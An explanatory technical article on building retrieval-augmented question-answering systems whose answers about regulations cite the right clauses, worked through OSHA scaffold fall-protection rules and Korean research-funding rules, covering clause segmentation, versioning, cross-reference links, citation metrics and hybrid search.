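# Keeping Language-Model Answers About Regulations Traceable to Their Source Clauses

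## What a traceable answer about a regulation is

Regulations are binding rules that a public authority writes under powers a legislature has given it. They settle, for example, how high a construction worker may stand before the employer must guard against a fall, or which costs a university may charge to a research grant. Americans spent 292.1 billion hours complying with 36,702 regulations between 1980 and 2020, about 3.2% of all working hours, according to an estimate cited in *RegNLP in Action* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Part of that work is finding out which rule covers a case.

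People now put such questions to language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. A model that answers from memory can misstate a rule or invent one, so builders usually have the system search the regulations first and write from the passages it finds, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The answer then comes with citations, which readers tend to treat as proof even though they often aren't. Audits reviewed in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) found that a substantial fraction of claims had no citation or the wrong one. Even an accurate citation of a real rule can accompany a false conclusion. This happens mostly because of how regulations are structured.

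### How a regulation is built

The basic unit is the clause, or provision, which is the smallest numbered unit that states a rule. US federal regulations are published in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). In the identifier 29 CFR 1926.501(b)(1), title 29 covers labor, part 1926 covers construction safety, 501 is a section of that part, and (b)(1) is a paragraph of that section. Part 1926 also has lettered subparts, such as L for scaffolds and M for fall protection, but the identifier does not include the letter. Someone who reads "see subpart L" still has to find the relevant clause.

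Definitions change what the clauses mean, and sometimes they depart far from ordinary usage. In subpart M, a "hole" is any gap of 2 inches or more in a floor or roof, and a "roof" does not include a floor that is temporarily the top of an unfinished building. A single sentence from a definition can also mislead badly. The definition of a personal fall arrest system, the harness-and-line equipment that stops a worker in mid-fall, lists "a body belt or body harness" among the parts, but its last sentence prohibits body belts for that purpose from January 1, 1998. A question-answering system that stored the two sentences separately could accurately cite the list in support of banned equipment.

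An exception may appear in the clause it limits or elsewhere. Paragraph 501(b)(15), which covers surfaces that no other paragraph covers, opens with a warning that 500(a)(2) may provide otherwise. The same exceptions limit paragraph 501(b)(1), which has no such warning. Two subparts can also refer to each other. Subpart M refers readers to subpart L for workers on scaffolds, and a note in subpart L refers them back to subpart M for workers installing the supports of a suspended scaffold.

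Regulations also come in layers. A legislature passes a broad statute and delegates the detail to a ministry or agency, which may issue standards and then guidance on how to read them. According to the Federal Register (1996), the US government's journal of new rules, Congress authorized the Secretary of Labor to adopt existing federal standards as safety standards, and the Secretary adopted the construction standards in 1971. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which now enforces them, also writes interpretation letters and files them under the individual paragraphs they explain. Ju and Lee assembled 12 South Korean documents on research funding in five tiers, from an act of parliament to a practitioner's manual. A single answer about that funding may need an obligation from the act, a condition from a decree and a money limit from an administrative notice.

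The layers do not carry equal weight. OSHA's letters explain the standards but cannot create new obligations for employers, and guidance may paraphrase loosely. For example, OSHA's *Scaffolding eTool*, an online guide, says the scaffold standard requires fall protection "at a 10 foot height", but the standard itself applies at more than 10 feet. A crew at exactly 10 feet would therefore need fall protection under the eTool's wording but not under the standard's.

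All of this changes over time. OSHA's *Fall Protection*, the agency's reference page for subpart M, lists the 1994 publication and six later changes, the latest in February 2020. Guidance also goes out of date, but this is harder to see. OSHA struck out part of one 2003 letter nine years later because its policy had changed, and the rest of the letter is still online.

### The scaffold question

A crew on a US building site is working on a scaffold 8 feet above the ground. Do the federal construction rules require the employer to provide fall protection, meaning guardrails, safety nets or personal fall arrest systems?

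The obvious clause is 1926.501(b)(1) of OSHA's *Duty to have fall protection*, which requires employers to protect each employee on a "walking/working surface" that has an unprotected edge 6 feet or more above a lower level. A scaffold platform seems to fit, because the definition covers any surface on which an employee walks or works and excludes ladders, vehicles and trailers without mentioning scaffolds. The platform is 8 feet up, so the answer looks like yes.

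The answer is no. Paragraph 1926.500(a)(2) lists situations that section 501 does not govern, and item (i) is work on scaffolds, which has its requirements in subpart L. Compliance Training Online's *Subpart M—Fall Protection* (2026) reprints this wording from the government's electronic CFR as of February 5, 2024. Within subpart L, 1926.451(g)(1) requires protection for each employee on a scaffold "more than 10 feet" above a lower level, and the crew is 2 feet below that height.

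In *Ladder jack scaffolds, fall protection, residential construction* (2003), OSHA answered a Florida building company that had asked at what height workers on ladder jack scaffolds need fall protection. OSHA quoted subpart M's 6-foot rule for house building, then explained that 500(a)(2)(i) takes workers on scaffolds out of subpart M, so they need protection above 10 feet, even on houses. The company had also asked about alternatives to the usual equipment. An OSHA directive allowed some in house building, but OSHA replied that they were not available on these scaffolds because the directive dealt only with subpart M.

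The answer also depends on the state. OSHA's *State Plans* lists 22 plans, run by 21 states and Puerto Rico, that cover both private and public workers in place of direct federal enforcement. A plan must be at least as effective as the federal program, but its rules can be stricter. For example, the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Railings and Toeboards* requires railings on built-up scaffolds 7½ feet or higher, unless the workers have other protection. Ladder jack scaffolds are among the exceptions. The answer for the same crew on an ordinary built-up scaffold in California would therefore be yes.

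### From question to answer in five steps

A RAG system reaches its answer by dividing the text, indexing it, retrieving passages, writing from them and showing the result.

Dividing means cutting the regulations into passages, ideally one clause each, and giving each passage a clause identifier, a fixed code the system can use to fetch the exact text. Gokhan and colleagues did this for the financial rules of Abu Dhabi Global Markets, a free zone in the United Arab Emirates. They turned 40 documents, about 640,000 words, into records whose identifiers preserve each passage's place in the hierarchy. Indexing then prepares every passage for search. The system may store the words in each passage or compute a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings.

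The system compares a question with the index, ranks the passages and keeps the best few, often ten. The language model receives these with the question and writes an answer with identifiers attached to its claims. The interface then shows the reader the answer, with each identifier linked to the text of its clause.

The scaffold question can go wrong early in this sequence. Read alone, 500(a)(2)(i) is one sentence that mentions no height and imposes no duty, and the words that make it an exception are in the paragraph above it. But 501(b)(1) is about employees, falling and a height in feet, as is the crew's question. A search that ranks passages by their resemblance to the question can easily put 501(b)(1) first and leave the exception out of the top ten. For this question 501(b)(1) is a distractor, a passage that resembles the question but does not govern it. Ju and Lee deliberately included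 three distractors in their collection, all documents from a neighboring Korean science statute that share much of the vocabulary but are legally out of scope.

Most questions may need only one passage, but many need more. Of the 27,869 questions that Gokhan and colleagues generated from the Abu Dhabi rules, 6,682, or about 24%, rest on two to six passages. A language model wrote those questions from groups of passages that the researchers chose, so the share reflects their procedure more than what compliance officers ask.

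### Four conditions

An answer about a regulation is traceable if its citations point to real clauses, those clauses support its claims, they are in force and apply to the case, and no governing clause is missing. Suppose the system tells the crew, "Yes. Employers must protect each worker who is 6 feet or more above a lower level (29 CFR 1926.501(b)(1))."

The citation resolves, meaning it leads to a real clause among those the system retrieved. A program can check this by looking up the identifier, but the check catches only invented clauses.

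A clause supports a claim when its text establishes the claim. Here, support depends on how the answer words the claim. The sentence about workers 6 feet up nearly paraphrases 501(b)(1), and a checker given only the two texts would probably pass it. The "Yes" is a claim about this crew on this scaffold, which 501(b)(1) cannot establish alone. Many answers join a well-supported general statement to an unchecked conclusion, and the citation after the statement seems to cover both.

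The answer fails on application. The 6-foot clause is in force, but it does not cover people on scaffolds. Judging whether a clause applies takes facts about the case as well as the text. Swanson (2000), in *Concrete Frame Association/David Morrill Inquiry*, considered workers on a platform of concrete formwork (the mold that holds wet concrete) about 8.5 feet up. A trade association argued for the scaffold rules and their 10-foot threshold. Subpart L defines a scaffold as any temporary elevated platform that supports employees or materials, and the formwork platform could fit that definition. Swanson, who headed OSHA's construction directorate, ruled that subpart M and its 6-foot threshold applied, because the definition of a walking/working surface expressly names formwork. The scaffold rules would have applied if the builders had put up the formwork only as a substitute for scaffolding.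 Two crews at the same height on similar-looking platforms can therefore fall under different clauses, and a system that does not establish what the platform is can only guess which clause applies.

The answer is also incomplete, because it omits both governing clauses. Completeness is the hardest condition to check, since a reader can't tell from the answer alone what is missing. It matters most when the correct answer is no, because the system then has to rule out the other clauses that might impose a duty, whereas one clause can establish that a duty exists. A reply that cites only 451(g)(1) reaches the right conclusion, but a site manager who remembers the 6-foot rule will reasonably suspect a mistake. Citing 500(a)(2)(i) as well shows why that rule does not apply.

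A reply that meets all four conditions might read: "Under the federal rules, the employer need not provide fall protection at 8 feet, because 500(a)(2)(i) places scaffolds under subpart L and 451(g)(1) requires protection only above 10 feet. A state with its own plan may set a lower threshold." The reply has to mention state plans because the federal answer is wrong for a crew on a built-up scaffold in California.

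### Counting the right clauses and the missing ones

Researchers measure these conditions to compare systems. An expert lists the governing clauses for a question, here 500(a)(2)(i) and 451(g)(1). Citation precision (P) is the share of cited clauses that are on the expert's list, and citation recall (R) is the share of the list that the answer cites. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low. If no cited clause is on the list, F1 is zero.

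Suppose an answer cites 501(b)(1) and 451(g)(1). One of its two citations is correct, so its precision is one half. It cites one of the two governing clauses, so its recall is one half, and its F1 is also one half. Other answers to the crew would score as follows.

| Clauses cited | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(b)(1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 501(b)(1), 451(g)(1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 451(g)(1) | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
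| 501(b)(1), 500(a)(2)(i), 451(g)(1) | 2/3 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 500(a)(2)(i), 451(g)(1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An answer that cites all three clauses loses a third of its precision, even if it mentions the 6-foot rule only to explain why that rule does not apply, which many readers would find helpful. The score therefore depends on the expert's decision about whether 501(b)(1) belongs on the list. It also depends on the size of the unit being matched. Ju and Lee count a citation as correct if it names the right article, even if the paragraph is wrong. Under an equivalent rule for sections, an answer that cited 1926.451(a)(1), which covers a different subject, would get full credit for 451(g)(1).

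Ju and Lee prioritize precision over recall because, they argue, a missed citation only leaves an answer incomplete, while an invented one carries severe risk. The scaffold question shows that a missed citation can also make an answer wrong. If the system misses 500(a)(2)(i), the 6-foot rule appears to govern and the answer changes from no to yes. That error leads only to some unneeded guardrails, but missing a clause that imposes a duty can leave workers without protection.

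Full coverage, the share of questions for which the system retrieved every governing clause, measures the same kind of loss at the retrieval step. If the ten passages for the crew's question include 451(g)(1) but not 500(a)(2)(i), retrieval recall is one half and the question fails full coverage. Average recall can hide many such failures. On 231 questions about the Korean research rules, Ju and Lee's best system averaged 63.8% recall within its top ten passages but retrieved every governing article for only 45.9% of the questions. Among the 57 hardest, where the answer depends on a condition and typically draws on several documents, recall was 43.4% and the system retrieved every governing article for only six.

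## Dividing regulations into clauses that can be cited

A question-answering system can cite only the units its builder has divided the regulations into. Some of those units, like the scaffold exception in 500(a)(2)(i), mean little without the text above them. Regulations come with numbered units, but the builder still has to extract them accurately from the published files and store each one with the context a reader would see on the printed page.

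### From the published file to separate clauses

The US government issues the CFR as PDF, plain text and XML, a format in which tags label the parts of a document. XML is the easiest for a program to divide. However, according to *Electronic Code of Federal Regulations*, the government's data catalog entry for these files, only the PDF and text versions of the annual edition have legal status, and the XML lacks images and may display with errors. A careful builder therefore divides the XML and links each clause to the official PDF.

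Working from the PDF alone can introduce other errors. The July 2009 print of OSHA's scaffold section requires a guardrail within 9½ inches of a walkway inside a scaffold, but the extracted text reads "91⁄2 inches" because the fraction loses its small type. Paragraph (b)(3) runs over a page break, so the page header and a line of printer's codes appear in the middle of the rule. A program can catch some of these errors, for example by checking the inches against the metric figure beside them, which is 24.1 cm and does not match 91 inches.

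The XML tags each title, part, subpart and section, but the paragraphs inside a section are not nested, and their labels are plain text at the start of a line. The program has to rebuild the hierarchy by reading the labels in order. The levels go from letters to Arabic numerals to small Roman numerals, so an "(i)" after "(h)" is the ninth letter, while an "(i)" after "(1)" is a Roman numeral. A single line can also open two levels. Paragraph (g) of the scaffold section begins "(g) Fall protection. (1) Each employee", which is the heading of (g) followed by the first words of (g)(1).

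Some binding text has no number, such as the opening sentence of section 451, which excludes aerial lifts, and the paragraph after (b)(1)(ii), which gives the exception to the planking rule in (b)(1). A program that looks only for numbers would drop both or attach them to the wrong clause. A program should also keep a record for any number marked "[Reserved]". The Office of the Federal Register, which publishes the CFR, uses that label to hold a place for future rules or to show that a gap is deliberate.

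Once the program has the units, it cuts the text at their boundaries. Many RAG systems instead cut every thousand characters or so, which suits continuous prose but can separate a regulation's requirements from their conditions. If the cuts were counted from the heading of paragraph (g), the first passage would contain the 10-foot threshold and end inside item (iii). Item (vii), which sets the protection for ordinary scaffolds, would fall in the third passage, without the condition that the duty begins only above 10 feet.

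Dividing regulations at legal units can still break up a provision if the builder also sets a maximum length. Ford, Rane and Leavy (2026), in *Navigating Global AI Regulation*, built a system covering 242 documents from 68 jurisdictions. They divided the legislation into articles and sections, but split any unit longer than 2,000 characters. When they asked what Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides, the system retrieved sentence fragments. The answer correctly described the right to have personal data erased, but only half of its claims were supported by the retrieved text, according to an automatic check. Article 17 is roughly 2,400 characters long, so the length limit is a likely cause, and a cut at 2,000 would fall among the exceptions at the end of the article.

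It is better to split a long clause at its next numbered level and repeat the lead-in in each piece. Such clauses are uncommon but can be very long. Half of the articles in Ju and Lee's Korean collection have 290 tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer, while the longest has 16,801.

The program then attaches context to each clause. *Reader Aids*, on the government's online edition of the CFR (eCFR), explains that each level of the hierarchy provides context for what it contains. The record for a clause should therefore include the headings above it, the lead-in of its parent paragraph and the definitions of the terms it uses. The table of power-line clearances in 451(f)(6) shows the danger of omitting this context. One row allows a scaffold within 3 feet of a line carrying less than 300 volts, but it falls under the heading for insulated lines. The minimum for uninsulated lines is 10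 feet. If the record left out the heading, a model could quote the row accurately and still give a dangerous answer about an uninsulated line.

The added context belongs in separate fields, so that the search can use all of it while a citation still leads to the exact words of the clause.

### Identifiers and markup schemes

A legal citation such as 29 CFR 1926.451(g)(1) identifies a clause, but it stays the same when the text changes. A clause identifier therefore also has to specify the version, usually by including a date.

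European publishers can use the European Legislation Identifier (ELI), which the Council of the European Union invited member states to adopt in 2012. An ELI is a web address whose parts have fixed meanings. For the GDPR, these are the type of act (reg), the year (2016), the number (679), and either a code for the text first published in the EU's Official Journal or the date of a consolidated version, which merges in later changes. A longer address links to a single article. ELI also includes a standard vocabulary for describing laws, so that publishers record dates and amendments consistently.

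Akoma Ntoso is an XML scheme for marking up legal text. It grew out of a United Nations project for African parliaments, and the standards body OASIS adopted it in 2018. Its tags nest articles, paragraphs and points, so a program can determine whether "(i)" is a letter or a numeral. The scheme distinguishes a law from each dated version of it. It also allows a clause to have two identifiers, one for its present number and one for its original number, so the clause stays traceable after a legislature renumbers the law.

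For US federal rules, the publishers of the online CFR already do much of the work of dating each version. They divide the XML files into smaller units and track those units over time, according to eCFR's *Developer Resources*, and any program can request the results without an API key. Readers can view the CFR as it stood on dates back to January 2017. Neither the online edition nor its XML is an official legal edition, so a system should use the online edition to find the right version and the annual PDF to confirm the wording.

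### Dates

A system needs a date for each clause because clauses in the same regulation can take effect at different times. According to a notice in the CFR volumes, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 29 CFR*, publication dates and effective dates also usually differ. OSHA (1996) published its scaffold rule on August 30, 1996, and most of it took effect on November 29. But employers did not have to comply with § 1926.451(e)(9) and (g)(2), which cover workers who put up or take down scaffolds, until September 2, 1997. OSHA left the effective date of § 1926.453(a)(2), on aerial lifts, to a later notice.

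A printed clause may also not be in force. Paragraph (b)(2)(i) requires several kinds of scaffold to be at least 12 inches wide. A note below it suspends that requirement for roof bracket scaffolds until November 25, 1997, or until OSHA completes further rulemaking, whichever is later. The 2009 print still included the note. The clause alone doesn't show whether the suspension had ended, so the record needs a status field that a person fills in.

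Each version of a clause gets a start date and an end date, which stays empty while the version is current. For a question about date d, the system takes the version for which start ≤ d < end. Usually d is today, but an investigator asking about a fall that happened in late 2009 needs the text in force then. The online edition does not go back that far. GovInfo keeps the older annual editions, complete from 1997, but they show the text only once a year, so the builder has to trace changes between editions.

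Amendment notes partly help with that tracing. OSHA's *Scaffolds*, the contents page for subpart L, lists six Federal Register notices between June 1993 and February 2020, but they cover the subpart as a whole, not particular paragraphs. One page number in the list also appears to be wrong. The list places the notice of August 9, 2010 on page 78133, but the Federal Register numbers its pages continuously through the year and didn't reach that page until December. The correct page is probably 48133. A program that imports such notes can compare dates and page numbers in the same way.

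Regulations sometimes adopt outside technical standards and give them the force of law. The Office of the Federal Register requires agencies to identify these standards by date and edition. A link from the clause should lead to the edition identified, even if the standards body has since issued a newer one.

### One record in full

The following record for 1926.451(g)(1) uses the text of the July 1, 2009 annual edition, which someone investigating a fall in late 2009 would need. The identifier's format is only an example.

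| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Clause identifier | us-cfr-29-1926.451-g-1@2009-07-01 |
| Citation for readers | 29 CFR 1926.451(g)(1) |
| Issuer and rank | OSHA; binding federal regulation |
| Headings | Part 1926 (construction), subpart L (Scaffolds), section 451 (General requirements), paragraph (g) (Fall protection) |
| Text | Three sentences, word for word, beginning "Each employee on a scaffold more than 10 feet (3.1 m) above" |
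| Section-wide limit | Section 451 does not apply to aerial lifts; see 1926.453 |
| Attached note | For employees installing the supports of suspension scaffolds, see subpart M |
| Items below | (i) to (vii), the equipment required for each type of scaffold |
| Defined terms | "Scaffold" and "lower level", both in 1926.450 |
| Links out | (g)(1)(i) to (vii); (g)(2), on workers who erect or dismantle scaffolds; 1926.453; subpart M |
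| Links in | 1926.500(a)(2)(i), which places fall protection on scaffolds under subpart L |
| Published | August 30, 1996 |
| Start date | November 29, 1996 |
| End date | Empty; first amendment to check is that of August 9, 2010 |
| Status | In force |
| Official copy | PDF of the CFR, title 29, July 1, 2009 |

The start date is almost 13 years before the edition date. OSHA lists no amendment to subpart L between November 1996 and August 2010, so the 2009 edition very probably repeats the 1996 wording. An answer that gave only the edition date would make the crew's rule seem newer than it is.

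Builders are most likely to omit the field for incoming links, because (g)(1) does not mention section 500. Without that field, a system that starts from the scaffold rule cannot explain why the 6-foot rule does not apply.

### Turning cross-references into links

Ju and Lee show how a program can collect such links. Their Operational Knowledge Graph is a network whose nodes are mostly articles and smaller provisions. They extracted 3,942 links of six types among 2,572 nodes from their 12 documents.

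| Link type | Connection | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | A provision and the unit that contains it | 1,730 |
| References | An article and another that it cites | 881 |
| Delegates to | A higher rule and the lower one that supplies the detail | 557 |
| Specifies | The same pair, from the lower rule up to the higher | 557 |
| Requires form | An article and an official form | 142 |
| Defines | A term and an article | 75 |

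Korean legislation uses standard phrases, so a program can extract the links with fixed rules. For example, the phrase "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree" produces a "delegates to" link. Because each link has a type, a search can follow some links and ignore others, such as those that only show containment.

Ju and Lee used fixed rules to link the articles, whereas several competing methods ask a language model to propose the links. They chose rules because a model can invent a link, while a fixed rule gives the same link and the same type each time. Fixed rules also take little computation to rerun after an amendment. Three competing methods made between 718 and 2,329 model calls to index the same collection, and theirs made none. That saving is small for 718 articles. Repeatability is the stronger reason to use fixed rules in a system meant for auditing, since an auditor who doubts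 a link can inspect the rule that produced it.

Fixed rules fail where the drafting is less regular. Ju and Lee expect trouble with other languages and with fields that rest on court decisions, and suggest combining rules with a model in those cases. Rules can also make mistakes on regular text. While preparing the test questions, Ju and Lee found that 38% of the items had paragraph numbers wrongly carried over from another article, and they corrected these with a further automatic check.

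OSHA's scaffold section would be a fair test of such rules. "Paragraph (g)(4) of this section" is easy to match. "Paragraphs (g)(1) (i) through (vii)" is a range, which the program has to expand into seven links. "Subpart M of this part" refers to a whole subpart, and finding the relevant paragraph requires understanding both texts. Some connections have no phrase to match. For example, the scaffold rules do not refer to the subpart M definition that decided the formwork case. A model or an expert could propose such a link, and the record should then show who or what proposed it.

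The six types may also be too few. Paragraph 500(a)(2)(i) excludes scaffold work from section 501, but this scheme would label it a plain reference, the same type as a pointer to further reading. Similarly, Article 51(4) of the Korean rules on research costs applies parts of Article 43 to universities, with "university" read in place of "government-funded research institute". A system that follows the link and quotes Article 43 as it stands would cite a rule that does not mention universities. Separate types for "limits" and "applies with changes" would let the system treat these clauses differently from ordinary references.

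### How much text a citation should cover

A builder who stores clauses separately can still choose how much text each citation covers. Broader citations are easier to get right. Ju and Lee's best system had a citation F1 of 54.9 out of 100 when it only had to name the right article, and 38.1 when the citation had to match the listed paragraph or item exactly. The scores of the four systems they compared it with fell by between 13 and 18 points when an exact match was required.

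Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* that easier scoring is only part of the explanation. They gave four language models, with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 585 questions in English, each with a complete source document. They divided the documents into numbered units of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 consecutive sentences, and the models cited units as they wrote. Another language model judged the citations for precision, the share of cited units with relevant content, and recall, a score of 0, ½ or 1 for how well the cited units together supported the statement. Because larger units contain more text, the researchers compared only statements that cited similar numbers of sentences in total.

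The smallest units, single sentences, never performed best. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, the best unit size was 4 or 8 sentences, and in the other four it was 16 or 32. Using the best size instead of single sentences raised F1 by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%. When the 70-billion-parameter model cited 8 to 15 sentences for a statement, its F1 was 0.37 with single sentences and 0.67 with units of eight. The correctness of the answers hardly changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that single sentences break the connections a claim depends on. In one of their examples, a sentence names a person and a later one states the family relationship, so neither supports the claim alone. An item in a regulation has the same problem when it is cited without its lead-in.

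The scoring favors larger units because a unit counts as relevant if any sentence in it is. Wang and colleagues reply that the recall measure does not depend on how the text is cut, and that recall usually fell at the largest unit sizes. That shows very large units do harm, but it is weaker evidence about single sentences, where low precision accounts for most of the loss. The 40% therefore probably overstates what a reader would gain.

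Two features of the experiment limit how far it applies to regulatory systems. The models always had the complete document, while a RAG system works from passages that may be incomplete or irrelevant. The researchers also did not measure how long people take to check a citation, although saving that time is the usual reason for keeping citations short. They found that citing single sentences often did not keep citations short. Statements with 8 to 15 cited sentences had about nine separate citations, and the judge found only 30% to 39% of them relevant. When the researchers checked 200 statements by hand, they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, and with units of 16 or more sentences they spent their effort finding the relevant part.

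Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue for citing parts of sentences instead of whole ones. They note that a long sentence may contain only one relevant phrase, especially in government documents and other formal sources, and that the relevant sentence may not name its subject. In their example, the question is when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The sentence with the date, 1981, refers only to "the reef" and goes on to list threats to it. Their citation omits the threats and adds the earlier clause that names the Great Barrier Reef. They annotated 800 examples this way to train models, and half of the examples needed more than one fragment. They scored the models on similarity to the human annotations and on ratings by another model, so the results do not show whether readers can check answers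 faster with these citations.

In both studies, a lone sentence often failed to support a claim. Their remedies can be combined for regulations: the model can cite a whole clause with its lead-in, and the interface can highlight the few words that decide the matter. For example, a claim about fall protection on an ordinary scaffold would cite the four sentences of (g)(1) with item (vii), and the interface would highlight "more than 10 feet". The finding about 4 to 8 sentences does not justify regrouping clauses to that length, because the experiment used arbitrary runs of sentences from encyclopedia articles, reports and similar documents, while a legal clause ends where its drafter chose to end it.

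### Controlling what enters the collection

Accurate records are of little use if the collection also includes unvetted documents. Yingyan He's (2026) master's thesis on UK building guidance, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, recommends that organizations admit documents only through an authenticated and logged process before indexing them. The rule should cover official amendments too. The thesis also recommends that answers state the instrument, edition and commencement date they rely on, and that people keep verifying safety-critical values.

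For the scaffold system, the approved list might start with the construction standards in part 1926. Whether to include guidance is harder to decide. OSHA's *Scaffolding eTool* misstates the 10-foot threshold in one place but uses the standard's wording elsewhere. If the builder includes the eTool, a crew at exactly 10 feet may get the right or the wrong answer, depending on which sentence the search returns. The rank field in each record lets the system prioritize the regulation, but someone has to fill it in when adding the document.

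When a regulation is amended, the builder has to create new records for the changed clauses, add an end date to the old records without deleting them, and rerun the link extraction. A person needs to check the links into each amended clause, because the clauses that cite it may now refer to a rule that has moved or changed meaning. The log should include the Federal Register notice, the date of the change, and the person who approved it. It should also include the date of the last check for amendments, because without it an empty end date could mean either that the clause is current or that the collection is out of date.

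With these fields, a citation can read "29 CFR 1926.451(g)(1), edition of July 1, 2009, in force since November 29, 1996". A site manager can see that the edition is old and ask for a newer one. The program should copy the dates from the record, because the model can get them wrong if it writes them itself.

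## Retrieving the governing clauses and filtering out irrelevant ones

Once every clause has its own record, the system has to pick out the few that govern a question. It can miss one of them, or it can pass the model irrelevant clauses that it then cites. A longer list is more likely to include the scaffold exception but also contains more irrelevant clauses. Most systems search broadly and then cut the list down in stages, and almost any of those cuts can remove an exception.

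### Searching by words and by meaning

Keyword search ranks clauses by the words they share with the question. The usual method, BM25, gives rare words more weight than common ones and adjusts for length, so that long passages do not rank higher just for containing more words. Keyword search suits regulations because drafters repeat defined terms instead of using synonyms. For the crew's question, 451(g)(1) and the exception in 500(a)(2)(i) both mention scaffolds, but 501(b)(1) does not. Most of subpart L also mentions scaffolds, so clauses on planking and access can rank alongside the exception. A question about "staging", a common site word for scaffolding, may match none of these clauses.

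Meaning-based search uses an encoder, a small language model that turns the question and each passage into vectors, and ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the question's. It can connect "staging" with "scaffold", but it tends to favor 501(b)(1) over the exception.

Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured what each kind of search contributes on the Abu Dhabi financial rules. Gokhan and colleagues had generated questions from those rules, but their published training and test questions came from overlapping documents, so Deußer's team split the questions again by document. They searched 13,705 passages for the answers to 3,191 questions and recorded Recall@10, the share of correct passages found in the first ten results.

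One retrieval system starts from LegalBERT, an encoder trained on legal text, and improves it in two stages. In entailment tuning, a program rewrites each question as a statement and hides about 80% of its words, and the encoder learns to restore them from the passage that answers the question. In contrastive tuning, the encoder processes 16 questions at a time with their passages and learns to move each question's vector toward its own passage's vector and away from the other 15. The system then combines the encoder's scores with BM25 keyword-matching scores.

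| Search method | Recall@10 |
|---|---|
| LegalBERT, untuned | 0.256 |
| After entailment tuning | 0.495 |
| After contrastive tuning as well | 0.732 |
| Fused with BM25 | 0.774 |
| BM25 alone | 0.678 |
| E5-large-v2, a general-purpose encoder, untuned | 0.758 |

Keyword search, which needs no training, beat the legal encoder until the second stage of tuning. Knowing legal vocabulary evidently does not make an encoder good at search. The fusion formula is a weighted average:

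score = α × (M / M_max) + (1 − α) × (K / K_max)

M is the passage's meaning-based score, K is its keyword score, and M_max and K_max are the highest scores any passage received for that question. Dividing by them puts both scores on a common scale. Deußer and colleagues set α to 0.8, so meaning counts four times as much as keywords. Fusion added only 0.042 to recall, but it raised the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct passage, from 0.518 to 0.594. Keyword search mostly moved passages the encoder had already found higher in the ranking.

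The margin over E5-large-v2 is less impressive than it looks. Before fusion, the tuned encoder scored lower than E5 (0.732 against 0.758), and the comparison does not include E5 fused with BM25. The researchers also chose how long to run contrastive training based on recall on these same questions. Splitting the questions by document removed 989 question–passage pairs, all from questions that need several passages, which made the set easier than the original. A builder without training data would probably do well to fuse a good general-purpose encoder with BM25 and tune it later.

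Other teams have reached similar results with similar methods. Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The First Workshop on Regulatory NLP*, reported on a competition in which 19 teams searched the same Abu Dhabi rules for answers to 446 unseen questions. Ten of the 16 teams that described their methods used BM25, usually with one or more encoders. The top three teams' Recall@10 scores were 0.787, 0.731 and 0.705, on a different selection of questions from Deußer's. The winner's top ten results missed about a fifth of the correct passages.

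The winning team merged its rankings by reciprocal rank fusion, which uses only the passages' positions, not their scores. A passage at position r in a ranking gets 1/(k + r) points, where k is a constant, commonly 60, and the system adds up its points across all rankings. This avoids putting different scores on one scale, but it favors passages that do moderately well in every ranking.

### Following cross-references

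An exception may rank low in every search but be one link away from a clause that ranks high. The search therefore has to follow incoming links as well as outgoing ones, since 500(a)(2)(i) refers to section 501 but the 6-foot rule does not refer back.

Ju and Lee first run a meaning-based search that returns 50 candidates. From up to ten of these, their system moves one step along links of the types "references", "delegates to" and "specifies". A linked clause receives 0.7 times the score of the clause that led to it, or the highest such score if several clauses led to it. Search and reranking alone retrieved every governing article for 39.0% of the 231 questions. Adding the link step raised this to 43.3%, or ten more questions.

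These questions make up RegOps-Bench, a test set for the Korean research-funding rules. Fifty-six are real questions from an official list, and a language model wrote the other 175 by adding actors, dates and institutions to these. Ju and Lee sorted the questions into four levels by the structure of the rules needed to answer them. The table compares plain meaning-based search with their full system.

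| Level | What the answer rests on | Questions | Full coverage, plain search | Full coverage, full system | Recall, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One reference, no condition | 48 | 85.4% | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| 2 | A condition, or at least two references | 81 | 48.1% | 59.3% | 73.3% |
| 3 | Several documents, or four or more references | 45 | 13.3% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| 4 | A condition combined with, for example, several documents or a sanction | 57 | 5.3% | 10.5% | 43.4% |
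| All | | 231 | 38.5% | 45.9% | 63.8% |

Coverage drops sharply between the second and third levels, where the rules begin to span documents. At the fourth level, a question has about six governing references on average, and the system must include all of them in its ten results. A site manager asking one of these questions would get an incomplete set of clauses nine times out of ten.

Retrieval worked much better on the simpler rules in the same study. Ju and Lee generated 100 questions from HIPAA, the US health-privacy rules, and every method they tried found between 90% and 100% of the governing provisions. BM25 scored 94% there and 34.8% on the Korean rules. A builder who tests only on questions that one provision answers could wrongly conclude that retrieval is solved.

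The Korean figures may be somewhat too pessimistic. Four practitioners checked 60 of the questions, and for 20% of them at least two thought the list of governing rules included too many. They raised this objection only about the model-written questions, and they never agreed that a rule was missing. The system is therefore marked wrong on some questions for omitting rules that the answer did not need. Real questions also averaged 2.2 references, against 4.1 for the model-written ones, so compliance officers probably face a smaller share of hard questions than the test contains.

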